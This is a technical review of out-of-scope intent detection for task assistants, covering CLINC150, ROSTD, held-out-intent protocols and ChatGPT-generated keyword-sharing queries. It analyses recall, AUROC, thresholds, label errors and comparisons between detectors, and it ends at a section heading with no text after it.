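The main version has three variants. One halves the number of training queries per intent to 50, one varies it between 25 and 100, and one raises the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250.

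### The first results

Larson and colleagues tried all three designs: an extra class, a threshold, and a separate in-or-out classifier. The table gives out-of-scope recall in percent. The separate classifiers started with 250 out-of-scope training examples. One version used only 1,000 in-scope queries to reduce the imbalance, and the other added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples.

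| Classifier | Extra class, 100 examples | Extra class, 250 examples | Threshold | Separate, fewer in-scope queries | Separate, with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.3 | 59.2 | 52.3 | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 47.4 | 53.9 | 49.1 | 52.8 | 32.4 |
| Rasa | 45.3 | 66.0 | 31.2 | 37.7 | – |
| Convolutional network | 18.9 | 34.2 | 30.9 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Support vector machine | 14.5 | 29.8 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
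| FastText | 9.7 | 32.2 | 28.3 | 22.7 | 31.4 |
| DialogFlow | 14.0 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 37.3 | – |

BERT was the most accurate on in-scope queries, at 96.9% with an extra class and 96.2% with a threshold, but both versions accepted about half or more of the out-of-scope queries. Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, had the best out-of-scope recall, 66.0%, when trained with 250 out-of-scope examples. Its in-scope accuracy was 90.9%.

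The Wikipedia sentences helped the three weakest classifiers they were tried on and hurt the two strongest. This may be because encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so a strong classifier can tell them apart by style and learn little about which requests are unsupported.

Out-of-scope recall for classifiers with an extra out-of-scope class mostly rose when Larson and colleagues cut the in-scope training data and left the out-of-scope examples alone. FastText's recall, for example, went from 9.7% to 23.2% when each intent had half as many examples. The researchers concluded that the ratio between the two kinds of training data matters. The ratio of in-scope to out-of-scope queries is 150 to 1 in the main version's training data and 4.5 to 1 in the test set. If a classifier correctly learns that a certain kind of query has a 10% chance of being out of scope at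 the training ratio, the chance at the test ratio is 79%, because the odds are 33 times higher. But the classifier still estimates 10%, so it will choose an intent if one of them has most of the remaining 90%.

### Tuning a threshold on mostly in-scope queries

Choosing a threshold has a similar problem, because out-of-scope queries have little effect on the validation score. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. The validation set has 3,000 in-scope queries and 100 out-of-scope ones. A system that never rejects anything therefore loses at most 3.2 percentage points if the score is the share of queries classified correctly, or 0.7 points if it is an average over the 151 classes.

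Suppose a stricter threshold would raise out-of-scope recall from 50% to 80% and lower in-scope accuracy from 96% to 94%. On the validation set, it would fix 30 errors and cause 60, so tuning on that set would not select it, even though it would fix 300 errors and cause only 90 on the test set.

Some results on the other variants fit this explanation. When the amount of training data varied between intents, the tuned thresholds gave both Rasa and the support vector machine a recall of 0.0%. BERT's recall stayed at 52.8%, presumably because its confidence separated the two groups well enough that rejecting some queries lost few correct answers.

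Maximizing the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall would favor the stricter threshold in the example, which gains 30 points of recall and loses 2 of accuracy. *AutoIntent* (Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that builds classifiers automatically and includes a rule for balancing the two measures. On CLINC150, the toolkit with a tuned threshold had an out-of-scope F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 76.8%. AutoGluon, a rival toolkit that they tested with an extra class for out-of-scope queries instead, scored 48.5%. In-scope accuracy was about 96% for both. Alekseev and colleagues attribute the difference in F1 to threshold tuning, though the toolkits also use different classifiers.

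### Scores from 2021 to 2026

By 2021, detectors could rank these queries far better than the first recall figures suggest. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) compared several classifiers trained without out-of-scope examples. All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Classifier and score | AUROC | In-scope queries rejected when 95% of out-of-scope ones are caught | Out-of-scope queries accepted when 95% of in-scope ones are |
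|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, maximum softmax probability | 91.5 | 31.7 | 43.9 |
| Convolutional network, maximum softmax probability | 94.1 | 26.4 | 24.4 |
| BERT, Mahalanobis distance | 97.3 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, maximum softmax probability | 97.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing word counts with the language model RoBERTa, which added 5.6 points of AUROC with the same confidence score. Switching from that score to Mahalanobis distance added another 1.3. The remaining errors included queries close to a supported intent, such as a request to read a friend's text message when the intent covers only sending one.

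Results for the extra-class design have barely changed. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, trained RoBERTa with 250 out-of-scope examples and got a recall of 58.1%, compared with 59.2% for BERT in 2019. In-scope accuracy was also about the same, at 96.0%. Their F1 score of 73.0% implies a precision of about 98%, so the classifier wrongly rejected only about 11 of the 4,500 in-scope queries but accepted 419 of the 1,000 out-of-scope ones.

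Large language models reject many more out-of-scope queries. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and the option of answering "out of scope", with no training examples. Its recall was 85.6%, but its in-scope accuracy was 89.2%, and its F1 score implies that it rejected about 158 in-scope queries. The language-model classifier in *Agentic Clustering* had a recall of 89.1% and rejected 96 in-scope queries.

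The RoBERTa detector from 2021 rejects 92.7% of out-of-scope queries at the threshold in the table's last column, more than either language model does, but it also rejects 225 in-scope queries. That threshold comes from the test scores. A developer would have to choose one without them and could get worse results.

Many other recent scores labeled CLINC150 come from different tests. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* reports the best results to date, but it treats some of the 150 intents as unknown, and its count of 22,500 samples matches the number of in-scope queries alone. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) puts all 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the test set and runs its experiments with 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents.

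Some methods also do without intent labels. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divide the probability a pretrained language model gives a text by the probability the same model gives it after fine-tuning on in-scope text. The pretrained model stands in for the unknown distribution of out-of-scope queries. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses this ratio as its baseline and calls it the state of the art. A detector trained without intent labels has a harder task than Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, so the two belong in separate rankings.

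### How a high AUROC can go with modest recall

An AUROC of 98.4% and a recall of 58% can come from similar detectors, because recall depends on the threshold. If in-scope and out-of-scope scores follow two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 98.4% puts their means 3.03 standard deviations apart. Recall then depends on how many in-scope queries the system is allowed to reject.

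| In-scope queries rejected | Number out of 4,500 | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 225 | 92% |
| 1% | 45 | 76% |
| 0.24% | 11 | 58% |

The first row is close to the 92.7% that Podolskiy and colleagues measured. The last row assumes as many wrong rejections as Rodrigues and Vas's RoBERTa classifier made, and its recall matches theirs. Their classifier may rank queries less well than the table assumes, since they do not report an AUROC and real scores are not exactly Gaussian. But its low recall could come entirely from rejecting too rarely, which training on 60 in-scope queries for each out-of-scope one would encourage.

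AUROC also makes weak detectors look better than they are when out-of-scope queries are the minority. *GOLD* (2021), a paper on generating training data for this task, recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve in such cases. With out-of-scope queries as the positive class, Podolskiy and colleagues measured an area of 66.7% for word counts and 94.5% for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance. The two methods differ by 28 points on this measure, compared with 7 in AUROC.

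### Mislabeled queries

Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the dataset. Podolskiy and colleagues found that "give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled out of scope even though weather is one of the 150 intents. They list mislabeled queries among the causes of their detector's worst errors on CLINC150.

*Agentic Clustering* reports the same query and eight errors in the other direction. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as requests to change a PIN, and three queries about a lost school report card are labeled as reports of a lost bank card. Each intent has 30 test queries, so the errors make up a sixth of the first intent's queries and a tenth of the second's. They look like the mistakes by workers that Larson and colleagues meant to move to the out-of-scope set.

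Correcting these nine labels would barely change that paper's results, raising recall from 89.1% to 89.3% and precision from 90.3% to 91.1%. But the nine come from examining one classifier's disagreements with the labels, so a full audit would probably find more. The official repository lists no releases, corrected or otherwise.

About 31 of every 100 queries written for the out-of-scope prompts are really in scope. If the reviewers missed one in twenty of those, about 1.6 would stay in the set alongside the 69 genuine out-of-scope queries, and roughly 2.2% of the out-of-scope labels would be wrong.

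The effect on AUROC is simple to work out. Let m be the share of out-of-scope test queries that are really in scope, and n the share of in-scope ones that are really out of scope. Take a detector that ranks every query correctly by its true status. When one query in a pair has the wrong label, both are really of the same kind, and their order is a coin toss. When both labels are wrong, the order is always reversed. The detector's AUROC is therefore

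(1 − m)(1 − n) + ½[m(1 − n) + n(1 − m)] = 1 − (m + n)/2.

The nine known errors lower the ceiling to 99.86%. If m were 2.2%, the ceiling would be 98.9%, only half a point above the RoBERTa detector's score. Differences of a few tenths of a point between detectors at this level could then reflect how they handle mislabeled queries.

The formula also limits how many labeling errors there can be. Since one detector reached 98.4%, m and n should add up to no more than 3.2%, provided that mislabeled queries get scores typical of their true kind. That assumption could fail if the training data contain the same mistakes, because a classifier would learn to accept requests to change a name as requests to change a PIN.

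Other intent datasets may have much higher error rates. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas used two automated methods to check a set of banking queries and found that 14% of its 10,003 training queries may be mislabeled. Removing those queries raised their classifier's F1 score by 4.5%. BANKING77 has no out-of-scope class, so its errors are mostly queries for one supported intent labeled as another. These errors lower in-scope accuracy but don't affect a test that covers only whether a query is in scope.

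### ROSTD, a second collected set

ROSTD adds out-of-scope queries to the English part of an existing multilingual dialogue dataset. It has 12 intents, which researchers sometimes merge into 3. Its test set contains about 8,600 in-scope and 3,000 out-of-scope queries. Podolskiy and colleagues describe the out-of-scope queries as mainly subjective, under-specified or over-emotional.

ROSTD is an easier test for most detectors. RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 99.8%, and at the threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope queries, it rejected only 0.5% of in-scope ones. A detector using only word counts reached an AUROC of 94.2%. An emotional remark differs in tone from a command to an assistant, so a detector can reject many of these queries without identifying whether the assistant supports the request. A high score on ROSTD is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector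 handles plainly worded requests such as the balance alert.

### Broad coverage, unknown nearness

CLINC150 is better suited to that question because the same crowdsourcing method produced its in-scope and out-of-scope queries. The two kinds are alike in length and style and, according to Larson and colleagues, often in topic. The limit of four queries per prompt also keeps any single subject from dominating. A detector that does well on CLINC150 has handled a wide range of things people might ask an assistant, in their own words.

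Larson and colleagues took the topics for their prompts from Quora and Wikipedia, and did not control how much each out-of-scope query shared with a supported intent. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* nevertheless counts CLINC150 as a near test because its in-scope and out-of-scope queries come from one dataset. Vocabulary alone is enough to identify many of the out-of-scope queries, since a detector using only word counts, which ignore word order, rejected 56% of them while accepting 95% of the in-scope queries.

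The out-of-scope queries are not labeled by how close they are to the supported intents, so overall recall cannot show whether a detector misses mostly near queries or far ones. Suppose 40% of them were near. Claude Haiku's recall of 85.6% could then mean that it rejected 98% of the far queries and 67% of the near ones, or 88% of the far and 82% of the near. In the first case, it would be much more likely to treat a request for a balance alert as a balance question. Distinguishing the two cases requires sorting the 1,000 test queries by hand or using out-of-scope queries whose relation to the supported intents is known from the start.

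## Intents held out from the same domain

Researchers can get out-of-scope queries that resemble supported ones by removing some intents from an existing dataset before training. If the developers of the three-intent banking assistant left out bill payment, "pay my electricity bill" would be out of scope for a classifier trained only on balances and lost cards. The query keeps its original intent label, so researchers know how it relates to the supported intents. It also comes from the same collection effort as the in-scope queries, so its style does little to distinguish it from them.

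This method cannot test how a classifier handles requests that no designer anticipated, because somebody thought every held-out intent was worth supporting and distinct enough to deserve its own label.

### Random removal

In the most common protocol, researchers randomly pick 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and train only on those. At test time, queries from all the other intents count as one extra class, "unknown". Li, Ouyang and colleagues take this protocol for *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024) from *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020). The 2020 paper introduced ADB, a detector that learns one spherical boundary around each known intent and rejects any query that falls outside all of them.

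A random draw does not control how similar the removed intents are to the kept ones. Suppose each of the 77 intents in BANKING77 has exactly one close match. The chance that a removed intent's match is among the kept intents is 25% (19/76) if 19 are kept and 76% (58/76) if 58 are kept. When the draw removes both members of a pair, the test does not measure whether the classifier can tell them apart.

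The share of known intents also changes the mix of in-scope and out-of-scope test queries, which affects F1 scores. The table shows the effect for BANKING77's 3,080 test queries, 40 per intent. The fourth column is for a system that rejects everything, and the fifth is for a hypothetical detector that always rejects 85% of out-of-scope queries and 10% of in-scope ones. The last column gives the results for Li and colleagues' detector.

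| Intents kept | Out-of-scope share of test queries | Chance that the close match is kept | Out-of-scope F1, rejecting everything (%) | Out-of-scope F1, fixed error rates (%) | Out-of-scope F1, Li and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 75% | 25% | 85.9 | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| 39 | 49% | 51% | 66.1 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| 58 | 25% | 76% | 39.6 | 78.9 | 71.3 |

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* reports the same downward trend for all the detectors it compares and attributes it to greater overlap between in-scope and out-of-scope queries. Overlap probably causes some of the fall, since more of the close matches are present. But the imaginary detector loses 11 points without getting any worse, and the real one loses 17, so much of the trend could be arithmetic.

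Scores at the 25% setting are particularly easy to overrate. ADB's out-of-scope F1 at that setting was 84.6%, slightly below what a classifier would score by rejecting every request. ADB was still far more useful than such a classifier because it also assigned supported requests to their intents, with an average F1 of 70.9%.

### Removing intents that are easy to confuse

Zhang and colleagues built two datasets to measure near and far detection separately. For the first, CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS, they picked two of CLINC150's ten domains at random, "Banking" and "Credit cards". They kept ten of each domain's 15 intents as in-scope and removed five that were similar in meaning to some of those ten.

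| Domain | Some of the removed intents | Some of the kept intents |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | bill_due, freeze_account, transfer | bill_balance, account_blocked, transactions |
| Credit cards | improve_credit_score, rewards_balance, report_lost_card | credit_score, redeem_rewards, damaged_card |

A classifier trained on the banking intents that were kept learns to recognize questions about how much a bill is, and then has to reject questions about when the bill is due.

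The second dataset, BANKING77-OOS, keeps 50 of the 77 intents in BANKING77 and removes 27. Zhang and colleagues chose the 27 at random, although *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024), a review, describes them as semantically similar to the others. The removed intents include some obvious pairs, such as "verify_my_identity" and "unable_to_verify_identity", or "card_not_working" and "virtual_card_not_working". If the draw had kept one intent from each pair, it would have been hard to separate from the one removed.

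Both datasets use CLINC150's collected out-of-scope queries as their far queries. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of these to check that they were far, and found four about banking and none about credit cards. They also found no overlap with BANKING77. This is evidence that the queries are far for an assistant that handles only banking or only credit cards. It is weaker evidence that they are far for an assistant that handles all of CLINC150's domains, because a query unrelated to banking may still be close to an intent in another domain, such as travel or cooking.

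### Near and far results

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on task-oriented dialogues. They used only five or ten examples per intent and no out-of-scope examples. They classed a request as out of scope if the model's maximum softmax probability fell below a threshold. RoBERTa did best overall, with the following results in percent.

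| Dataset | Examples per intent | Near recall | In-scope accuracy, near test | Far recall | In-scope accuracy, far test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 5 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 97.0 | 83.8 |
| Credit cards | 5 | 86.8 | 64.5 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| BANKING77-OOS | 5 | 83.1 | 43.0 | 93.9 | 62.1 |
| Banking | 10 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 83.9 | 81.0 | 94.6 | 87.5 |
| BANKING77-OOS | 10 | 79.1 | 59.7 | 94.0 | 70.3 |

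Both tests use the same in-scope queries, but in-scope accuracy usually differs between them because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each test. They chose the threshold that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall, a rule from *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), which tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A higher recall can therefore result simply from a stricter threshold.

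The first row gives the cleanest comparison because in-scope accuracy is 83.8% in both tests, which suggests that tuning produced the same threshold. RoBERTa accepted 21.6% of near queries, about seven times the 3.0% rate for far ones.

On BANKING77-OOS, recall alone understates the difficulty of near out-of-scope queries. With five examples per intent, near recall is 10.8 points below far recall, but reaching that recall also lowered in-scope accuracy by 19.1 points. The sum of recall and in-scope accuracy is 126.1 for near queries and 156.0 for far ones. A system that rejected every query would score 100, with perfect recall and zero in-scope accuracy.

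Comparing models by recall alone would be just as misleading. With five examples on BANKING77-OOS, BERT had a near recall of 90.9%, higher than RoBERTa's 83.1%, but BERT's in-scope accuracy was 25.4%. Across the five models, three test domains and two training sizes, near recall was lower than far recall in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were ALBERT and ELECTRA on Banking with five examples, and in both the near threshold lowered in-scope accuracy by at least nine points. The sum of accuracy and recall was lower for near queries in all 30 comparisons, by 8 to 33 points.

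These near results also somewhat favor the detector, because the queries used to tune the near threshold came from the same removed intents as the test queries. Developers of a real assistant would not know which unsupported requests to tune for, and would have to use one threshold for both near and far queries.

### Why the precision figures mislead

Zhang and colleagues also report out-of-scope precision. For RoBERTa on Banking with five examples, it was 78.6% in the near test and 92.9% in the far test. Most of this difference comes from the size of the test sets, since the near test has 350 out-of-scope queries and the far test has 1,000, while both use the same 500 in-scope queries.

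In the near test, the system correctly rejected about 274 queries, and its precision of 78.6% means it wrongly rejected about 75. In the far test, it correctly rejected 970 and wrongly rejected about 74, nearly the same number. With only 350 far queries and the same recall, far-test precision would have been about 82%, and the gap in precision between the two tests would have shrunk from 14 points to 3.

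On BANKING77-OOS the sets are close in size, with 1,080 near queries (27 intents with 40 each) and 1,000 far ones, so precision is more informative. With five examples, RoBERTa's precision was 46.3% in the near test and 68.7% in the far test. In the near test it caught 83% of the out-of-scope queries, but the precision figure implies that it also wrongly rejected about 1,040 of the 2,000 in-scope queries, compared with about 430 in the far test.

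Classifiers did worse on BANKING77-OOS than on the two CLINC150 domains, even though the intents removed from BANKING77 were random and those removed from the CLINC150 domains were chosen to be confusing. With 50 kept intents in a single domain, a randomly removed intent is likely to closely resemble one of them anyway, and 50 intents are harder than ten to learn from five examples each. Comparing the two datasets therefore cannot show how much deliberate selection matters. Measuring its effect would require removing intents both ways from the same dataset and keeping the same number each time.

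More training data did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the available examples, its confidence on near queries rose. Misclassified queries from a removed intent mostly went to one or a few in-scope intents.

### Hiding the shared words

The classifier may make these errors because it reacts to keywords, like the earlier example that sends anything with "balance" to the balance intent. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the pairs of removed and kept intents that the fully trained RoBERTa confused most. For each pair, they found the five most frequent words that both intents used, ignoring common function words, and hid them in the development queries. They replaced each hidden word with the placeholder that marked missing words for RoBERTa to guess during pretraining.

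For bill_due and bill_balance, the hidden words were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". One query from bill_due, the removed intent, became "i [mask] to [mask] what day i [mask] to [mask] my water [mask]". RoBERTa still assigned it to bill_balance, with a confidence of 0.84. Confusion also persisted in most of the other heavily confused pairs.

The result shows that the classifier can make a confident mistake without the shared keywords. A filter that ignored or down-weighted those five words would not have caught this query.

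But this does not show that the classifier ignores words. "Water" is still visible, and people mention water bills when they ask how much they owe. RoBERTa may also have recovered the missing words, since it was pretrained to fill such gaps and the last word, "bill", is easy to guess. The embedding could therefore carry much the same information as before, and the classifier could still be relying on it.

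In the second published example, Zhang and colleagues hid "credit", "score", "tell", "want" and "like" in a query about improving a credit score, which left "i'd [mask] to make my [mask] [mask] better". RoBERTa then chose credit_limit_change, with a confidence of 0.86, instead of either intent in the pair under study, improve_credit_score and credit_score. The visible words no longer mention a credit score, and a request to make something better does resemble a request to raise a limit. The hidden words may have influenced which intent the classifier chose, even though it remained confident without them.

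Hiding five words in ordinary in-scope queries, as a control, would help separate these explanations. If confidence still stayed above 0.8, the test would mostly show that RoBERTa assigns high confidence to incomplete sentences. Replacing the shared words with unrelated ones, so that the model could not infer the originals, would test reliance on keywords more directly. Researchers can also keep the keywords and change the request, as they do when they generate out-of-scope queries from the vocabulary of supported intents.

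### How much newer detectors gain

Most later work has held out intents at random, and its gains look largest against a weak baseline, maximum softmax probability. The 2020 paper that introduced ADB gave this baseline a fixed threshold of 0.5. With 75% of BANKING77's intents known, *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* lists an out-of-scope F1 of 46.1% for this baseline and 69.4% for DA-ADB, a successor to ADB.

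The same confidence score ranks queries better than 46.1% suggests. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) reports the score's AUROC with a fine-tuned BERT as 93.0% on CLINC150 and 85.4% on BANKING77, averaged over the three shares of known intents. If scores followed two Gaussians with equal spread, an AUROC of 85.4% would allow an out-of-scope F1 of about 63% at the 75% setting with the best threshold. In that case, a large part of DA-ADB's advantage could come from where it sets the boundary.

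Lee and colleagues' method appends the same extra text to a request and to known examples of its predicted intent, then compares how much the classifier's uncertainty changes in each case. They expect confidence to be less stable when it is based on a misleading feature. On BANKING77, the best version raised AUROC only to 86.0%.

Li and colleagues enclose known intents in several small spheres each instead of one. They argue that unknown intents can lie inside a known intent's region as well as between regions, and that a single sphere can't exclude those inside without also excluding supported requests. Their method splits the training embeddings into small clusters, called "granular balls", and sets each ball's radius to the average distance of its members from the center. It rejects any request that falls outside every ball. With 39 known intents, the best setting used 104 balls, an average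 of about 2.7 per intent. At the 75% setting on BANKING77, the method's out-of-scope F1 was 71.3%, compared with 66.5% for ADB.

This idea fits the errors that Zhang and colleagues found, where the classifier assigned requests from a removed intent to one particular kept intent. But it helps only if the embeddings leave a gap between the two intents. If questions about a bill's amount and its due date are mixed together in the embedding space, even smaller balls will cover both.

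*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026) also uses several clusters per intent, with a small sentence encoder that gets no further training. On BANKING77 with 75% of intents known, its out-of-scope F1 was 86.5%, 17 points above DA-ADB's, but its average F1 on known intents was 70.3%, compared with DA-ADB's 85.9%. Wrong rejections can explain only part of that loss, since an out-of-scope F1 of 86.5% means the gate rejected at most about a tenth of the in-scope queries. The rest must come from confusing supported intents with one another, and the paper attributes the loss to the small models that choose the intent after the gate. The method also used some out-of-scope examples to set the width of the boundaries, which Li and colleagues did not.

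### DETER and DROID

The highest scores under this protocol come from DETER, described in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, and its successor, presented in *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025). Both systems feed each request through two frozen encoders, a general sentence encoder and one adapted to intent queries by learning to reconstruct sentences from damaged copies. A small network combines the two embeddings and chooses between the known intents and an extra out-of-scope class. The system also rejects the request if the top probability is below 0.7.

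Some of the training examples for the extra class are synthetic. The system takes embeddings h_α and h_β of queries from two different known intents and mixes them as θh_β + (1 − θ)h_α, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The other training examples for the class are general questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset.

| BANKING77 intents known | DA-ADB, known F1 (%) | DROID, known F1 (%) | DA-ADB, out-of-scope F1 (%) | DROID, out-of-scope F1 (%) |
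|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.1 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 96.6 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 87.9 | 81.9 | 94.4 |
| 75% | 85.9 | 89.1 | 69.4 | 91.2 |

DETER's out-of-scope F1 was slightly higher, at 93.3% with 75% of the intents known. But these figures mix near and far queries. Both papers add CLINC150's 1,200 collected out-of-scope queries to every test set, including BANKING77's, where they are easy to tell from banking requests. With 75% of the intents known, the BANKING77 test set has about 760 near queries and 1,200 far ones. A detector that rejected all the far queries, accepted all the near ones and made no other mistakes would have an out-of-scope F1 of 75.9%, which is above DA-ADB's 69.4%. DROID could have scored 91.2% while rejecting as few as 58% of the near queries, though it may have rejected many more.

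DA-ADB was probably tested without the extra queries, in which case the out-of-scope columns compare results on different tests. The DETER paper says it follows results published with TEXTOIR, a toolkit for this task, and DROID repeats most of the DETER paper's baseline figures. The same figures appear in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, which describes BANKING77 without any added queries. DROID also gives identical softmax results for CLINC150 and StackOverflow, a set of programming questions, so at least one baseline row is wrong.

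Training on the removed intents might explain the higher F1 on known intents, which is 12 points above DA-ADB's at the 25% setting; extra far queries cannot. The DETER paper states that "unselected intents" served as out-of-scope examples during training and validation. Rashwan and colleagues describe these intents as held out until testing, but their dataset statistics list 6,884 queries from them under BANKING77's training data. If the systems trained on those queries, they had already seen the test topics. Qian and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on the same held-out intents, and it likewise rejected most of the near queries but few of the far ones.

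The choice of encoder also has a large effect. Rashwan and colleagues tested several versions on BANKING77. With 25% of the intents known, the encoder adapted to unlabeled CLINC150 text scored an F1 of 90.8% on known intents and 95.6% on out-of-scope requests, compared with 65.6% and 89.8% without that adaptation. The adaptation may have helped because CLINC150 includes banking and credit card requests, or because the added far queries also come from CLINC150, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

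### Would the gains hold on confusable intents?

None of these newer papers reports results on intents that researchers removed because they were easy to confuse. DROID's synthetic examples seem poorly suited to such intents. Mixing a request to block a card with one to pay a bill gives a point somewhere between the two intents. A question about a bill's due date is likely to be very close to the bill-payment intent, so training the system to reject points between intents would probably do little to help it reject that question.

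*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports a related limit. Its detector records which internal features of a language model are most active in each layer and flags a request when the sequence from layer to layer is unusual. The method was competitive on datasets with a few broad classes, but with a 2-billion-parameter model it did much worse on CLINC150. The paper's explanation is that many of the 150 intents activate overlapping sets of features, which are too coarse to tell the intents apart. More features might help, but only if they capture differences such as the one between an amount and a date.

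Zhang and colleagues tried more advanced training on their own datasets, using two methods based on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place similar texts close together and different ones far apart. Neither method gave promising improvements on near or far queries.

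## Queries generated to share words with supported intents

To test whether a classifier relies on a query's keywords, researchers can hide them or keep them and change what the user wants. Li, Larson and Leach (2024) did the latter by asking ChatGPT for questions that contain words typical of a supported intent but are unrelated to it. For find_phone, a CLINC150 intent for locating a misplaced phone, ChatGPT wrote "how do i find and locate a lost pet".

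### How ChatGPT wrote the queries

Li, Larson and Leach found the five most frequent words in each intent's training queries, after reducing words to their dictionary forms and dropping function words and anything shorter than three letters. They then gave GPT-3.5 two of these words, the intent's name and five of its queries, and asked for a question that used both words but was unrelated to the intent. They requested four questions for each pair of words, and kept earlier answers in the conversation to discourage duplicates.

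Using two words was a compromise, because questions generated with one word looked less like supported requests, and with three or more ChatGPT often left a word out or wrote a question that was in scope.

| Dataset | Supported intent | Required words | Generated query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | change_language | french, english | are french and english official languages in canada |
| BANKING77 | exchange_rate | foreign, know | do you know any foreign exchange officers nearby |
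| BANKING77 | card_arrival | track, sent | can i track my sent documents |
| HWU64 (home assistant) | alarm_set | wake, tomorrow | what are some tips to wake up refreshed tomorrow |
| ATIS (air travel) | flight_time | time, open | what time does the golden gate bridge open |
| Snips (voice assistant) | BookRestaurant | book, reservation | can i book a reservation for the flight |

Five words make ten pairs, so each intent can have up to 40 questions. This matches the 6,000 questions that ChatGPT wrote for CLINC150's 150 intents. At 40 per intent, the 1,440 questions for BANKING77 would cover only 36 of its 77 intents, so the results for that dataset may reflect fewer than half of them.

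### What the checks removed

ChatGPT then checked whether each question it had generated was related to the intent that the question was supposed to avoid. It checked the questions that passed against the names of all the intents in the dataset, to see whether they belonged to any of them. Li, Larson and Leach reviewed the questions that passed both checks by hand.

| Dataset | Generated | Passed first check | Passed second check | Kept after review | Share kept |
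|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 6,000 | 4,442 | 2,278 | 2,266 | 38% |
| BANKING77 | 1,440 | 1,169 | 742 | 734 | 51% |
| ATIS | 640 | 458 | 226 | 220 | 34% |
| Snips | 280 | 200 | 95 | 90 | 32% |
| HWU64 | 2,720 | 1,903 | 438 | 422 | 16% |
| Total | 11,080 | 8,172 | 3,779 | 3,732 | 34% |

The reviewers removed only 47 of the 3,779 queries that had passed both checks, so the remaining labels probably contain few errors. But ChatGPT wrongly rejected some out-of-scope queries. Li, Larson and Leach do not consider these losses critical, because their goal was to generate hard out-of-scope queries.

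The wrong rejections probably affected what kind of query remained. The first check was whether a question was related to the intent, and a request for a balance alert is related to a balance question even though the assistant can't carry it out. Such a check tends to discard queries that are close in meaning to the intent and keep those that only share words with it, like the one about the lost pet.

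### Results on five datasets

Li, Larson and Leach trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on in-scope queries only. For comparison, they used CLINC150's collected out-of-scope queries, after removing any that fitted an intent in the other datasets. They also dropped two intents from HWU64 because those intents covered such a wide range of requests that little would have been out of scope.

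The table gives BERT's results with maximum softmax probability as the score. In-scope queries are the positive class for FPR95.

| Dataset | AUROC, collected | AUROC, generated | FPR95, collected | FPR95, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.968 | 0.914 | 0.121 | 0.326 |
| BANKING77 | 0.964 | 0.810 | 0.205 | 0.639 |
| ATIS | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.179 | 0.245 |
| Snips | 0.956 | 0.864 | 0.223 | 0.400 |
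| HWU64 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 0.392 | 0.462 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope queries, the banking classifier accepts 64% of the generated queries and 21% of the collected ones. The energy score also accepts generated queries more often than collected ones on BANKING77 and CLINC150, as one would expect if the shared words raise a supported intent's logit. The other two models give similar results.

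These error rates are more informative because Li, Larson and Leach did not select queries for their ability to fool a classifier. *OutFlip* (2021) describes an earlier method that repeatedly generates out-of-scope samples that are difficult for a particular reference model. It leaves the problem of making those samples fluent and meaningful to future work.

The area under the precision-recall curve is misleading here because it depends on the make-up of the test set. On Snips, for example, it rises from 0.982 for the collected queries to 0.993 for the generated ones, although AUROC falls. Snips has only 90 generated queries, compared with up to 1,000 collected ones.

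### Why BANKING77 suffers most

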